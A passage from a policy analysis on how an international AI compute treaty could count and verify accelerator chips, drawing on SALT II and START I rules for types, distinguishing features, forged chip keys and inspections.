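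A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Many chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is the same at either length. If a chip's TPP differs between lengths, the highest value counts. Some chips can skip zeros in their calculations, which lets the manufacturer advertise a higher speed, but TPP excludes this gain.

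### Performance density

The 2023 rule placed its strictest controls on chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Because manufacturers could avoid this threshold by selling smaller chips for customers to combine, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic silicon. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area. The strictest controls also cover any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls cover chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

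Suppose a manufacturer has a chip with a TPP of 16,000 on 800 square millimeters of silicon, a density of 20, and splits the design into eight chips of 100 square millimeters. Each has a TPP of 2,000, which is below 4,800, but the strictest controls still apply because the density is still 20. The manufacturer would need to split the design into at least eleven chips to bring the TPP of each below 1,600.

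The accountable total is less open to this trick, because eight chips rated at 2,000 each add up to the same 16,000 as the original. A treaty would need performance density mainly to decide which chips to count. A schedule that ignored small chips would need some such test, or owners could build large uncounted clusters from them. The US rule also exempts chips below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. If a treaty copied this exemption, whether a chip counted would depend partly on how its manufacturer advertised it.

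### One fleet in two units

The choice of unit can change which party appears to be ahead. Suppose two parties have the following legacy chips, and that the B200 turns out to have a forgeable key like the H100's. For illustration, the numbers of chips are invented and the values for each chip approximate Nvidia's advertised specifications.

| Type | TPP per chip | Memory bandwidth per chip (terabytes per second) | Party A's chips | Party B's chips |
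|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 120,000 | 0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 0 | 20,000 |

Party A's total is 120,000 × 5,000 plus 20,000 × 15,800, or 916 million TPP. The same calculation in each unit gives:

| Unit | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 140,000 | 50,000 |
| TPP | 916 million | 1,194 million |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 58,000 | 75,600 |
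| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 307,000 | 260,500 |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 91,600 | 77,800 |

Party B is 30 percent ahead by TPP, but Party A is 18 percent ahead by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The order of the three chip types also changes, with the A100s contributing the least TPP and the most bandwidth across both parties.

Both quantities matter because different AI tasks are limited by different parts of the chip. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can do it. When a trained model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units are often waiting for data. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 but has roughly 40 percent more memory bandwidth.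 A schedule based on TPP alone would count the two chips the same.

US regulators now use both measures. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government may approve exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A treaty could cap total TPP and total memory bandwidth separately, much as START I limited both warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them. Inspectors would have no extra work, since they could use one count of the chips for both totals, but negotiators would have to agree on two numbers instead of one.

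### Setting the number for each type

START I counted each missile of a new type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it, with a minimum based on what the missile could lift. The equivalent for a chip is the highest TPP anyone has demonstrated at any bit length. An H100 would therefore count as 15,800 TPP whatever its current settings. Running it at a quarter of its speed would not lower the number, because the owner of a legacy chip could reverse the firmware change that slows it and hide the reversal with a forged report.

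Under US rules, a chip's TPP is the highest value its manufacturer claims, so the manufacturer could understate it. The 2026 rule reduces this risk by having an independent laboratory choose a sample from each batch and check its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips. The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since it went on sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts only laboratories with headquarters in the United States, so a treaty would need laboratories that every party trusted. They should test every number format the hardware can handle, including any missing from the datasheet.

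This is easier in one respect than it was for missiles, because a government can buy an H100 and take it apart, which neither superpower could do with the other's missiles. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) maintain a survey of the peak performance and power that companies have announced for their accelerators, which could serve as a cross-check. Chips that a country makes and uses only at home would be harder to test, and the minimum would matter most for them.

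The area of the silicon could play the part of a missile's throw-weight, since no firmware can change it. Let *T* be the highest TPP demonstrated, *a* the area, and *d* the best performance density that any known accelerator achieves with the same manufacturing process. With START I's 40 percent, the attributed number would be

max(*T*, 0.4 × *d* × *a*).

Suppose a party declares that a new accelerator has a TPP of 3,000. Its silicon measures 800 square millimeters, and the best chip from the same process has a density of 20. The minimum is 0.4 × 20 × 800, or 6,400, so each chip counts for 6,400 unless a test shows more. Measuring the area means opening the package, which would probably ruin the chip, but one or two samples would be enough for a whole type.

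The fraction has to be well below one because designs differ in how much silicon they devote to arithmetic, and manufacturers routinely switch off defective parts. The density must also come from a comparable chip. The A100 and the H100 both have a little over 800 square millimeters of silicon, but their densities are about 6 and 19. With the H100's density in the formula, an A100 would count for about 6,400, although it can deliver only 5,000. Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent to rule out such overcounts.

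Even with the right manufacturing process, the formula would fail for a large chip built for another purpose, such as the main processor of an ordinary server, which may have a lot of silicon but little capacity for AI. START I had a joint commission decide whether its minimum applied to fundamentally new designs, and a chip agreement would need a similar commission.

### Presuming that every rack is full

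START I counted each deployed launcher as holding a missile. Similarly, an inspector could count every accelerator slot in a rack as holding the most powerful type of chip that fits. A hall with 1,000 servers of eight slots each would count as 8,000 chips, without anyone opening a server. If 5 percent of the slots were empty, the count would include 400 chips that were not there, which the owner could avoid by removing the unused servers. That is far cheaper than blowing up a silo, so overcounting should be less of a problem for chips than it was for warheads.

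Spares are a bigger difficulty. START I could leave spare missiles out of the warhead count because they were of little use without a launcher. A stored accelerator needs only a compatible server, which takes up a few shelves of a rack, so an agreement would have to count stored chips as well. A chip under repair could then be counted twice, once in the storeroom and once for its empty slot. To avoid this, each site's count could be the number of its slots or the total number of its chips, whichever was larger.

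### Chips that work together

Ten warheads count as ten whether they are on one missile or ten, and a warhead does not become more powerful when its owner deploys another beside it. But chips can work together on a task that none of them could do alone. For example, a model with 400 billion 16-bit weights takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least ten H100s, and training it takes several times as many. Ten thousand H100s scattered among ten thousand offices cannot train a large model the way they could on a fast network.

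Adding up the chips' peak speeds still gives a valid upper limit on their arithmetic, because networked chips never exceed that sum. They usually fall well short of it because they spend time waiting for one another. But the total does not show how concentrated the chips are. A party with one cluster of 50,000 chips would have the same accountable total as a party with 500 separate clusters of 100.

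The parties could respond by attributing computing power to clusters. Scher and Thiergart describe how limiting the connections between groups of chips would make this possible. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal connections, but its link to the outside would be too slow for training a model with chips outside it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange very large corrections to its weights, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart expect this limit to require minor changes to existing equipment and physical monitoring of the chips, but no access to the owner's code.

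Under an agreement, all chips would count in full unless the owner had isolated them in this way and inspectors had checked the links. If isolated chips counted at half, for example, 12,800 H100s in groups of 128 would add 101 million TPP instead of 202 million. The owner could reverse the isolation by running new cables, so the parties would have reason to limit the total credit, as START I did for downloading.

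Without such checks, it would be risky to count small clusters at less than their full computing power just because they are far apart. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one training run among several sites, could allow groups of perhaps 5,000 chips to work together. A government trying to evade a limit would have a reason to accept the lower efficiency of distributed training. The presumption that all of a party's chips can work together will often be too strict, but it would not have to change each time distributed training improved.

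### Speed and total work

TPP measures speed, while many proposals limit the total number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the higher one. If Party A's whole fleet in the example could work as one cluster at the same efficiency, it would reach the higher threshold in about ten hours. A cap on legacy chips limits how much prohibited work a party could do and how fast. The parties would still have to check what the chips were doing, because a fleet this size could break such a rule within a day.

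*Compute accounting* is one way to do this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which inspectors check whether the work an owner declares adds up to the amount the chips did, as estimated from power meters and similar sensors. The sensors would be outside the chips, so a forgeable key would not matter, and they could be added to existing chips. However, many of the necessary techniques are unfinished.

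The number in the schedule would be a poor starting point for these accounts. An honest owner whose H100s ran at half their peak speed could explain only half the operations that 15,800 TPP implies, and would seem to be hiding the rest. The accounts should therefore use a realistic estimate, even though the cap requires a number that an owner cannot easily exceed. Baker and colleagues list modeling how efficiently a given cluster can run a given task as an open research problem.

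### How better software affects a fixed number

The warheads counted under START I did not become more destructive between 1991 and 2009, when the treaty ended, but a chip can become more useful without any physical change, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues therefore expect models trained at their upper threshold to become more capable over time, and would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a violation takes less computing power, more actors can commit one, and the facilities become harder to find.

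Suppose the number of operations needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, a fleet that counts as 100,000 H100-equivalents can do what took 800,000 at the start.

The parties could periodically adjust for better software. If it helps all chip types equally, they could leave the schedule alone and lower the cap. Dividing the cap by some factor has the same effect as multiplying every chip's units by that factor, but the parties would have to renegotiate one number instead of dozens. They would need to revise the schedule only when software helped some types more than others. For example, a reliable method of training with 4-bit numbers would help the B200, which has circuits for such numbers, more than the H100.

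Revising the cap could be painful, because in this example it would have to fall to an eighth of its original level in three years to keep pace. A party that had been at the limit would have to give up seven-eighths of its legacy computing power. If every revision needed unanimous consent, the party with the most old chips would have good reason to refuse. The parties could agree on a decline in advance, but even a cut of 20 percent a year would leave the cap at 51 percent of its original level after three years, about four times the level needed. When the US government allocated computing power to countries, its Bureau of Industry and Security declined to set allocations for later years, citing changes in the AI industry, geopolitics and security needs.

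A cap on legacy chips alone is therefore unlikely to keep up with rapid progress in software. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training algorithms. This would address the cause of that progress, but research is much harder to count than chips.

### What owners would keep and discard

START I's discount for bombers gave both sides a reason to keep more of their weapons on aircraft. A chip schedule would have similar effects wherever a chip type's assigned computing power did not match its usefulness. An owner who had to get below a cap would keep the chips that were most useful per unit of assigned computing power and discard the rest.

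Suppose the cap is 600 million TPP, again for illustration, and Party A has to give up 316 million. It could give up all 20,000 of its H100s, or keep them and give up 63,200 A100s. If the party mainly wants to generate text, it will prefer to give up the H100s, because that leaves it with 240,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth instead of about 181,000. A schedule based on TPP undercounts the A100's value for generating text, so the party would end up with a fleet of its oldest chips.

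Where power is scarce, however, the owner might keep the H100s. An A100 draws about 400 watts at full load and an H100 about 700, but the A100 uses nearly twice as much power per unit of TPP. A cap on memory bandwidth would instead encourage an owner who trains models to discard A100s, because they provide only slightly more than half as much TPP per unit of bandwidth as H100s.

Owners would get rid of overcounted chips first. The accelerator that can deliver 3,000 units but counts for 6,400 uses more than twice its share of the cap. Its owner might scrap it, ask for a new test, or sell it to a country outside the agreement. Overcounting also gives owners more reason to hide chips, because hiding one of these accelerators frees 6,400 units of the cap for declared chips, and the owner can still use the hidden one.

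For the agreement as a whole, overcounting is still the safer error. It makes the cap stricter and encourages owners to replace legacy chips with trusted ones, if those count at their real value. Undercounting would encourage owners to keep the chips that inspectors can verify least. However, overcounting would mostly burden the party with the older fleet, which would have to agree to the schedule.

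## Types and distinguishing features, on missiles and on chips

A schedule that assigns each chip type a fixed amount of computing power works only if inspectors can tell which type they are looking at. If the schedule has a separate legacy tier, they must also tell legacy chips from trusted ones. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem in the 1970s with silos and bombers that looked alike from a satellite but had very different capabilities. They adopted a *type rule*, under which every item of a type counts as having a capability if any one item has it. An owner who wanted some items to count differently had to give them a *distinguishing feature* that the other side could see.

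### One test counts for the whole type

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set special limits for missiles with *MIRVs*, reentry vehicles that one missile can aim at separate targets. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for such missiles, with no more than 820 of them on land. But several Soviet missile types could carry either one reentry vehicle or many, and satellites could not show how many a given missile carried.

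The treaty, reproduced in *SALT II Text* (1979), therefore relied on tests. A missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had ever flight-tested it with two or more independently aimed reentry vehicles, even if other tests had used only one. If the owner had developed and tested a launcher for such a missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, except test and training launchers. In *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, Lowenthal (1982) summarizes the rule as "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed." SALT II never entered into force, but START I reused much of its method.

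A type rule can overcount heavily. Lowenthal considered an American proposal to limit each side to 5,000 missile warheads, and calculated the effect of counting every missile at the largest number of reentry vehicles ever tested on it. The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650 warheads but would have counted for 3,850. The count for the 308 Soviet SS-18s would have risen from 2,108 to 4,312. Lowenthal adds that owners would have a reason to load every missile fully, since it would count as full anyway. This incentive matters less for chips, because most owners already run them as fast as they can.

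### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule caused the most trouble at two Soviet missile fields. Around the end of September 1976, Fred Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk had 180 launchers between them, all of the kind the United States associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11 instead, but there was no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators were willing to count every other SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher as MIRVed, but they wanted an exception for these two fields, where they said most of the missiles had no MIRVs.

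A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave up the exception in a meeting with Carter. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko called the American concern "artificially contrived" and insisted that satellites could distinguish the two kinds of launcher by their visible features. But he agreed to count all the launchers at both fields toward the limit of 820. He linked this to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles, and called the decision painful.

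Some Americans also thought the silos were easy to tell apart. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman argue that silos for MIRVed missile types looked significantly different from others and needed different command facilities. These differences would have helped to detect a MIRVed missile in a silo built for a simpler one. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Americans faced the reverse problem, because simpler missiles were in the kind of silo used for MIRVed missiles. Even if the Soviet Union had proved what was in each silo, it could have installed SS-19s later without rebuilding anything.

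The treaty therefore names both fields and counts every launcher there as MIRVed. If most of the 180 launchers still held missiles without MIRVs, then more than 90 launchers without MIRVed missiles counted toward the Soviet limit of 820, using up over a tenth of it. To avoid more such disputes, SALT II required launchers built or converted after it took effect to have external design features that showed whether they were for MIRVed missiles. The treaty exempted construction programs already underway.

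### Differences in function and in appearance

Bombers were harder to classify because those that carried cruise missiles were often the same model as those that did not. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) records a closed hearing in which Senator John Glenn asked how either side would know how many of the other's bombers could carry cruise missiles. "They look the same as any other," he said.

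For most exceptions, SALT II required *functionally related observable differences*, which are features visible to satellites that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. An aircraft without a bomb bay or any attachments for weapons, for example, cannot serve as a bomber. An *externally observable difference* only has to be visible. For example, the US Air Force later added a rounded fairing, where the wing meets the body, to B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairing made those aircraft identifiable by satellite, but a B-52G without it could have carried the missiles just as well.

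The treaty accepted a purely external difference in a few cases. A B-52, for example, was excluded from the cruise missile category if it looked different from the B-52s in it. The risk was probably tolerable because a misclassified B-52 would still count toward the overall limit as a heavy bomber. An aircraft removed from the heavy bomber category altogether had to meet the functional standard.

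The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a bomber type, as tankers to refuel other planes. SALT II gave the Soviets six months from the treaty's entry into force to make functional changes showing that these 31 could not serve as bombers. The Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, needed no changes. The parties agreed that it was a different type in its existing configuration, and that this set no precedent.

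START I made a similar exception for 37 Soviet naval aircraft, the Bear D, but attached conditions. According to the commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union gave assurances that the planes had only maritime equipment, exhibited them to the Americans and accepted restrictions on where it could base them.

### "Distinguishable" and "new type" in START I

START I combined the functional and external standards. The State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines "distinguishable" as different on the basis of the "totality of functional and external differences" that national technical means, such as satellites, can observe. The inspecting party decides whether those observations are conclusive. If it decides they are not, the differences must be visible during an inspection.

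Under the type rule for bombers, since some B-52s carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every B-52 counted as carrying them unless it was distinguishable from those that did. No B-2 counted as carrying them, because nobody had flight-tested such a missile from a B-2. The treaty also counted any bomber whose area seen from above exceeded 310 square meters as a heavy bomber, unless its owner satisfied the other party that it had neither the range nor the cruise missiles of one.

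A missile was a *new type* if it differed from every type declared earlier in at least one of these ways:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage
- launch weight, by 10 percent or more
- the length of the missile without its front section, or of its first stage, by 10 percent or more
- the diameter of the first stage, by 5 percent or more
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of at least 5 percent in the length of the first stage

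Missiles were compared with declared types, so an owner could not evade a threshold by making a series of small changes. A missile that gained 9 percent in launch weight, and then another 9 percent, would be almost 19 percent heavier than the declared type and would count as new. But the throw-weight test left a gap, because a missile could lift 20 percent more and remain the same type if little else changed.

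Cruise missiles needed another rule because, as Milburn and Watman note, an outside observer cannot tell whether one has a nuclear warhead. START I counted every long-range missile of a type as nuclear, whatever it carried, if the type was first flight-tested from a heavy bomber on or before December 31, 1988. A type first tested later could count as non-nuclear only if it was in fact non-nuclear and distinguishable from the nuclear ones. The American commentary gives the example of Tacit Rainbow, a canceled non-nuclear missile that the United States first tested after that date. It would have been exempt if it had the distinguishing features that the treaty required.

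### What an inspector can check on a chip

Milburn and Watman put the resolution of the best American satellites at six inches to a foot. An accelerator is small enough to carry in one hand and is used indoors, so any distinguishing feature on a chip must be one that inspectors can check inside the building.

| Feature | What it indicates | What an owner could do to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Label and serial number | Claimed type, date and identity | Print a new label, or rewrite the number stored on the board |
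| Module and connector | Which server boards accept the chip | Remount the chip on another module, with difficulty |
| Silicon and memory stacks under the heat sink | Design and generation | Very little |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth, in a test | How much the chip can hold and how fast it can read it | Hide part of the capacity or slow it down |
| Arithmetic speed, in a test | The least the chip can do | Slow the chip down |
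| Reply to a cryptographic challenge | Which key the chip holds | Forge the reply if the key is an old one |

A serial number is the easiest feature to read and to fake. It has no effect on what the chip does, so in SALT II's terms it is merely external. The layout of the silicon is much better evidence of a chip's type, because a new label doesn't give an A100 the layout of an H100. Inspectors have to take a server out of use and remove the heat sink to see the layout, so they would do this for a sample and check the rest by module and connector.

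Different types of chip can still look alike. The H100 and the H200 use the same processor design, and both have six blocks of memory around the processor, though only five of the H100's are in use. An inspector could not tell the two apart by counting the blocks, but could by testing how much memory each chip has, because the H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141.

A speed or memory test can prove that a chip has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Altered firmware can make a chip seem slower than it is or seem to have less memory, but it cannot make the chip exceed what its hardware can do. Inspectors would have to run the test on their own server with no network connection, because otherwise a faster machine elsewhere could do the work.

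Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market by switching off much of the Hopper design's arithmetic capacity. Its TPP is about 2,400, compared with the H100's 15,800. If the chip's owner could switch the missing units back on, an H20 should count as an H100, just as an SS-11 in an SS-19 silo counted as an SS-19. If Nvidia has disabled them permanently in the silicon, the H20 has a functional difference and can have its own, lower number. A speed test cannot show whether the change is permanent, so engineers from the other parties would have to take apart a few samples and study how Nvidia switched the units off.

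### When a revised chip becomes a new type

Manufacturers revise their chips often, so an agreement would need thresholds, like those for missiles, to determine when a revised chip counts as a new type. For example, an accelerator could count as a new type if its TPP, memory capacity or memory bandwidth differed by at least 10 percent from those of every declared type, or if its silicon area differed by at least 5 percent. Any change in the number of pieces of silicon or in the signature scheme would also make it a new type. The H200 would count as a new type because of its memory.

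A chip 9 percent faster than the H100 would still count as an H100 under these thresholds, so a party with 20,000 of them would have the capacity of 21,800 ordinary H100s. Counting by the highest speed demonstrated discourages parties from classing faster chips as H100s, because a single test of one would raise the speed assigned to all the party's H100s, including older ones that cannot reach it. The party would do better to declare the faster chip as a new type.

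The signature scheme needs its own criterion because a manufacturer could replace it without changing anything else. Suppose Nvidia released a version of the B200 with a post-quantum key but the same silicon area, memory and speed. The performance thresholds would put both versions in one type, even if the original used an elliptic-curve key and only the new version could prove its identity.

### A type rule for keys

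The type rule also suggests how to decide when a trusted chip becomes a legacy chip. If one party shows that it can forge an H100's signature, it can probably forge the signature of any chip that uses the same scheme. An agreement could therefore move all those chips to the legacy tier together, including those whose signatures no one has forged.

This would avoid arguments about individual chips, but it would give a government that disliked remote monitoring an incentive to forge a signature in public or leak a manufacturer's signing key, because its whole fleet would then leave the trusted tier.

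Suppose a party has 20,000 H100s, or 316 million TPP, and is close to its cap on legacy chips. If the cap stayed the same, a rival could put the party in violation overnight by exposing the weakness in the H100's key. If the cap rose permanently by 316 million, any party that wanted less monitoring would have good reason to spoil its own keys. A temporary increase, perhaps for a year, seems the best compromise because it would give an honest owner time to replace the chips or attach outside monitoring devices without permanently rewarding an owner who spoiled its own keys.

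A forgery might never become public, so the parties also need a procedure for handling suspected forgeries. START I's definition of "distinguishable" is a useful model, because one party's doubts were enough to require an inspection but did not by themselves change how an item counted. Similarly, one party's doubts about a signature scheme could immediately entitle it to more inspections, but moving the chips to the legacy tier would require a demonstration or a joint decision.

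### A legacy chip presented as trusted

An owner with too little room under the legacy cap might pass off some legacy chips as trusted. If the trusted generation has a different module and connector, an inspector can detect the deception by opening a server. The deception is harder to detect if both versions use the same module, as the two versions of the B200 might. A manufacturer could print a colored mark on the new version, but the mark would be only external, and an owner could print it on the old version too.

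The functional difference between the versions is that only trusted chips have a post-quantum key. Inspectors cannot see the key, but they can test for it. They would put the chip in their own server, inside a metal enclosure, and send it a random number to sign. A legacy chip could not produce a valid reply. The enclosure would block radio signals, so that a trusted chip in another room could not answer in its place.

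Over a network, a trusted chip could answer for a legacy one. But each trusted chip has one key, and a register would show if the same key appeared twice, so the owner could not use this to increase the number of chips counted as trusted. The owner could only put a legacy chip in a trusted chip's declared place and use the trusted chip elsewhere. If the two were far apart, the delay in the replies might reveal the swap, and an inspector who tested the chip in the rack would discover it.

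SALT II's negotiators faced a similar problem with two missiles that they could hardly tell apart. Milburn and Watman explain that the Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile outside the treaty, consisted of the first two stages of the three-stage, intercontinental SS-16. Their mobile launchers were identical. Critics feared that the Soviet Union would stockpile third stages and suddenly turn its SS-20s into SS-16s. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

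The nearest equivalent for chips would be a ban on making legacy and trusted versions that fit the same module. The parties would have to agree to it before manufacturers designed their first post-quantum accelerators. SALT II's requirement for distinguishable silos applied only to future construction, so it came too late for the 180 silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

### A trusted chip in the legacy tier

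An owner might also want to move chips into the legacy tier. That tier limits how many chips a party has but reveals little about how they are used, so it would be the better place for secret work. The owner could declare new chips as legacy ones or claim that their attestation had failed.

START I had no equivalent problem with bombers. An owner who converted an ordinary nuclear bomber to carry cruise missiles only had to notify the other side, because the bomber would then count for more against the treaty's limits. The American commentary explains that "there is no cheating scenario in such a conversion." The reverse conversion lowered the count, so the new count applied only after an inspection, or after 20 days if the other side chose not to inspect.

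Moving a chip between tiers in either direction would require an inspection, because a move into the trusted tier frees room under the legacy cap and a move out of it ends remote monitoring. The agreement should also include a closed list of legacy types, so that owners cannot choose the tier themselves. A chip of any other type would have to be a trusted chip or it would violate the agreement, even if its owner was willing to count it at the higher rate.

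Some trusted chips will lose the ability to sign through ordinary faults. If this happened to 1 percent of a fleet of 50,000, the owner would have 500 chips that belonged in neither tier. The agreement could require the owner to remove them from their servers and store them under seal until the manufacturer replaced them. Manufacturers know roughly how often their chips fail, so a party that reported five times the normal rate could expect an inspection.

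### A forged report for a chip that has moved

Suppose a party still has 20,000 H100s in the trusted tier, secretly learns to forge their signatures and moves 400 of the chips to a hidden site. The monitoring body still receives 20,000 valid reports.

Only physical checks can reveal this. If the 400 slots are empty or contain dummies, 2 percent of all slots are wrong, and an inspector who tested 150 slots at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong slot. That is a small number of tests for such a large fleet, and they do not depend on any signature. The parties would therefore be wise to keep some random inspections of trusted chips even while they have no reason to doubt the keys.

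If it can do so before the inspectors arrive, the owner would do better to fill the gaps with 400 H100s from another declared site and send them back afterward. Each site would pass inspection, although the party would be 400 chips short overall. To prevent this, inspectors could order a halt to all chip movements between sites and then visit several sites at once.

They could also record a unique feature of each module that does not depend on a key. For example, X-rays can show the random pattern of tiny bubbles in the solder under a chip, which an owner would find much harder to copy than a serial number. But making and comparing the images takes time, and heat can change solder over the years, so this method would suit a sample better than a whole fleet.

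In the legacy tier, forging a signature would gain the owner nothing, because inspectors would not rely on signatures. The danger is greatest between the first successful forgery and the day the other parties learn of it.

### Devices that could make a legacy chip trusted

Chips in the legacy tier need not stay there permanently. A device outside the chip could combine the timed replies that Scher and Thiergart discuss with the sensors that Baker and colleagues describe, and hold its own post-quantum key. If that key became suspect, inspectors could replace the device.

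The practical unit would be the server. Inspectors would check that it held eight H100s, close it inside a tamper-evident case and attach a device. The device would detect if the case was opened, measure power and control the network connection. Its timed replies would show roughly where the server was. A fleet of 20,000 H100s would need 2,500 devices, and a team that sealed 20 servers a day would finish in 125 working days.

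The sealed case and the device could largely replace attestation as evidence of a chip's location, but evidence about its firmware is harder to restore. Inspectors could load approved firmware before closing the case, and the device could block later updates. But inspectors would have to be sure that no old, altered firmware remained in the server, and they can no longer rely on attestation from legacy chips to confirm this.

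The device should therefore not be enough by itself to make an H100 a trusted chip. The parties could accept the server into the trusted tier if inspectors had installed the firmware and the device also monitored the chips' work. Otherwise, the server should stay in the legacy tier, where the device would still reduce the number of inspectors' visits.

START I's conversion rules give a reasonable timetable, in which the server would count as legacy until inspectors had finished the work. The treaty's 20-day deadline would be a bad idea here, because a party could ask to convert thousands of servers at once and let the time run out. If the case was opened or the device stopped reporting, all eight chips would immediately return to the legacy tier, adding about 126,000 TPP to the total. Some devices will fail by accident, so owners would need spare room under the cap. If 1 percent of the 2,500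 devices failed, 200 chips would return, adding about 3.2 million TPP.

The owner would fear that a foreign-made device inside its data center could be used for spying, and the other parties would not trust one that the owner had built. The parties could build the devices together and let each side pick some at random from every batch to take apart. Nobody has tested a device of this kind against a government with unlimited time alone with it.

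### A cut-off date

A cutoff based on date of manufacture could help keep new chips out of the legacy tier, but a government with influence over a manufacturer could have new chips backdated. The evidence for a chip's date of manufacture is a label, a serial number and the manufacturer's records, and H100s that Nvidia made two years apart can be identical in every other respect.

START I avoided this problem for cruise missiles by using the date of each type's first flight. A flight test is more public than the assembly of a single missile. For chips, the equivalent would be the date a type first went on sale, which is easy to establish for products like the H100. Types first sold before the cut-off would be legacy types, except any whose signatures the parties still accepted. Later types would have to be trusted and distinguishable from the legacy ones. Chips that a government made only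 for itself have no public sale date, so inspectors would have to treat them as new unless their owner declared them at the start.

START I's cut-off date also fell two and a half years before the treaty was signed in July 1991, so neither side could rush to test a missile in time. If the cut-off for chips were set in the future, a government that expected legacy chips to face less monitoring would buy as many as it could before that day.

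A cut-off date for chip types would not stop a manufacturer from making more chips of an old type. An H100 made ten years after the cut-off would still be a legacy chip. The agreement would have to end production of legacy types, or at least count every new chip toward the cap from the day it left the factory, as START I did with missiles.

The cut-off date for legacy chips should also stay fixed, because a moving date would let each generation enter the less monitored tier simply by getting old. START I used a moving date for one purpose. It allowed an owner to reclassify a heavy bomber as non-nuclear only if the first aircraft of its type had arrived at a base more than ten years earlier.

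### Separate sites for each tier

START I kept missiles of the same type with different numbers of warheads at separate bases. An agreement could similarly keep legacy and trusted chips in separate buildings. An inspector in a legacy building would then only need to check that every chip was of a legacy type. Any other chip would be a violation, and the inspector would not need to work out its tier.

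Many data centers have several generations of chips in the same building, and moving them would be expensive. Separate halls would be enough if each had its own entrance and network. Otherwise an owner could use trusted chips for the visible part of a job and send the rest to legacy chips in the next hall.

The doors between the halls would need guarding. START I allowed inspectors to build barriers around certain missile factories and check the containers and vehicles that left. Inspectors at a data center would have to search people and equipment far more closely, because an accelerator fits in a backpack while an intercontinental missile needs a very large vehicle. Seals on the servers would probably be less intrusive.

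If an owner preferred to mix its chips, the parties could adopt the solution from Derazhnya and Pervomaysk and count everything in the hall under the stricter rule. Suppose a hall holds 1,000 H100s and 1,000 trusted chips with a TPP of 36,000 each. If the two types were kept apart, only the H100s would count toward the legacy total, adding 15.8 million. In a mixed hall, all 2,000 chips would count, adding 51.8 million. The trusted chips would also have to keep sending their reports, because otherwise owners could escape monitoring by mixing chips. The owner could lower the count at any time by separating the chips and inviting an inspection.

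Repair workshops would need an exception, because they would receive broken chips of both kinds. The agreement could limit the number of workshops and the number of chips in each, and require the owner to record every chip that arrived or left.

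## Declared weapons that nobody could check

START I let inspectors check a missile against the number of warheads attributed to its type, but the treaty did not cover nuclear cruise missiles aboard warships. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged declarations about those missiles and accepted a ceiling on them, without inspections. A legacy tier of chips that depended on owners' declarations would resemble this arrangement more than anything in the treaty itself. The two countries also made several other promises that neither could fully check, and some of those had much larger effects.

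### Cruise missiles at sea

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that carries a warhead. The American Tomahawk came in nuclear and conventional versions, and ships and submarines could carry either. Satellite images can show how many ships are in a port but not which missiles are on board.

For most of the START I negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to limit nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States refused because it did not consider these missiles strategic weapons and considered limits on them "inherently unverifiable," according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, another part of the US officials' commentary. As a compromise, the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged identically worded declarations on July 31, 1991, the day the presidents signed START I.

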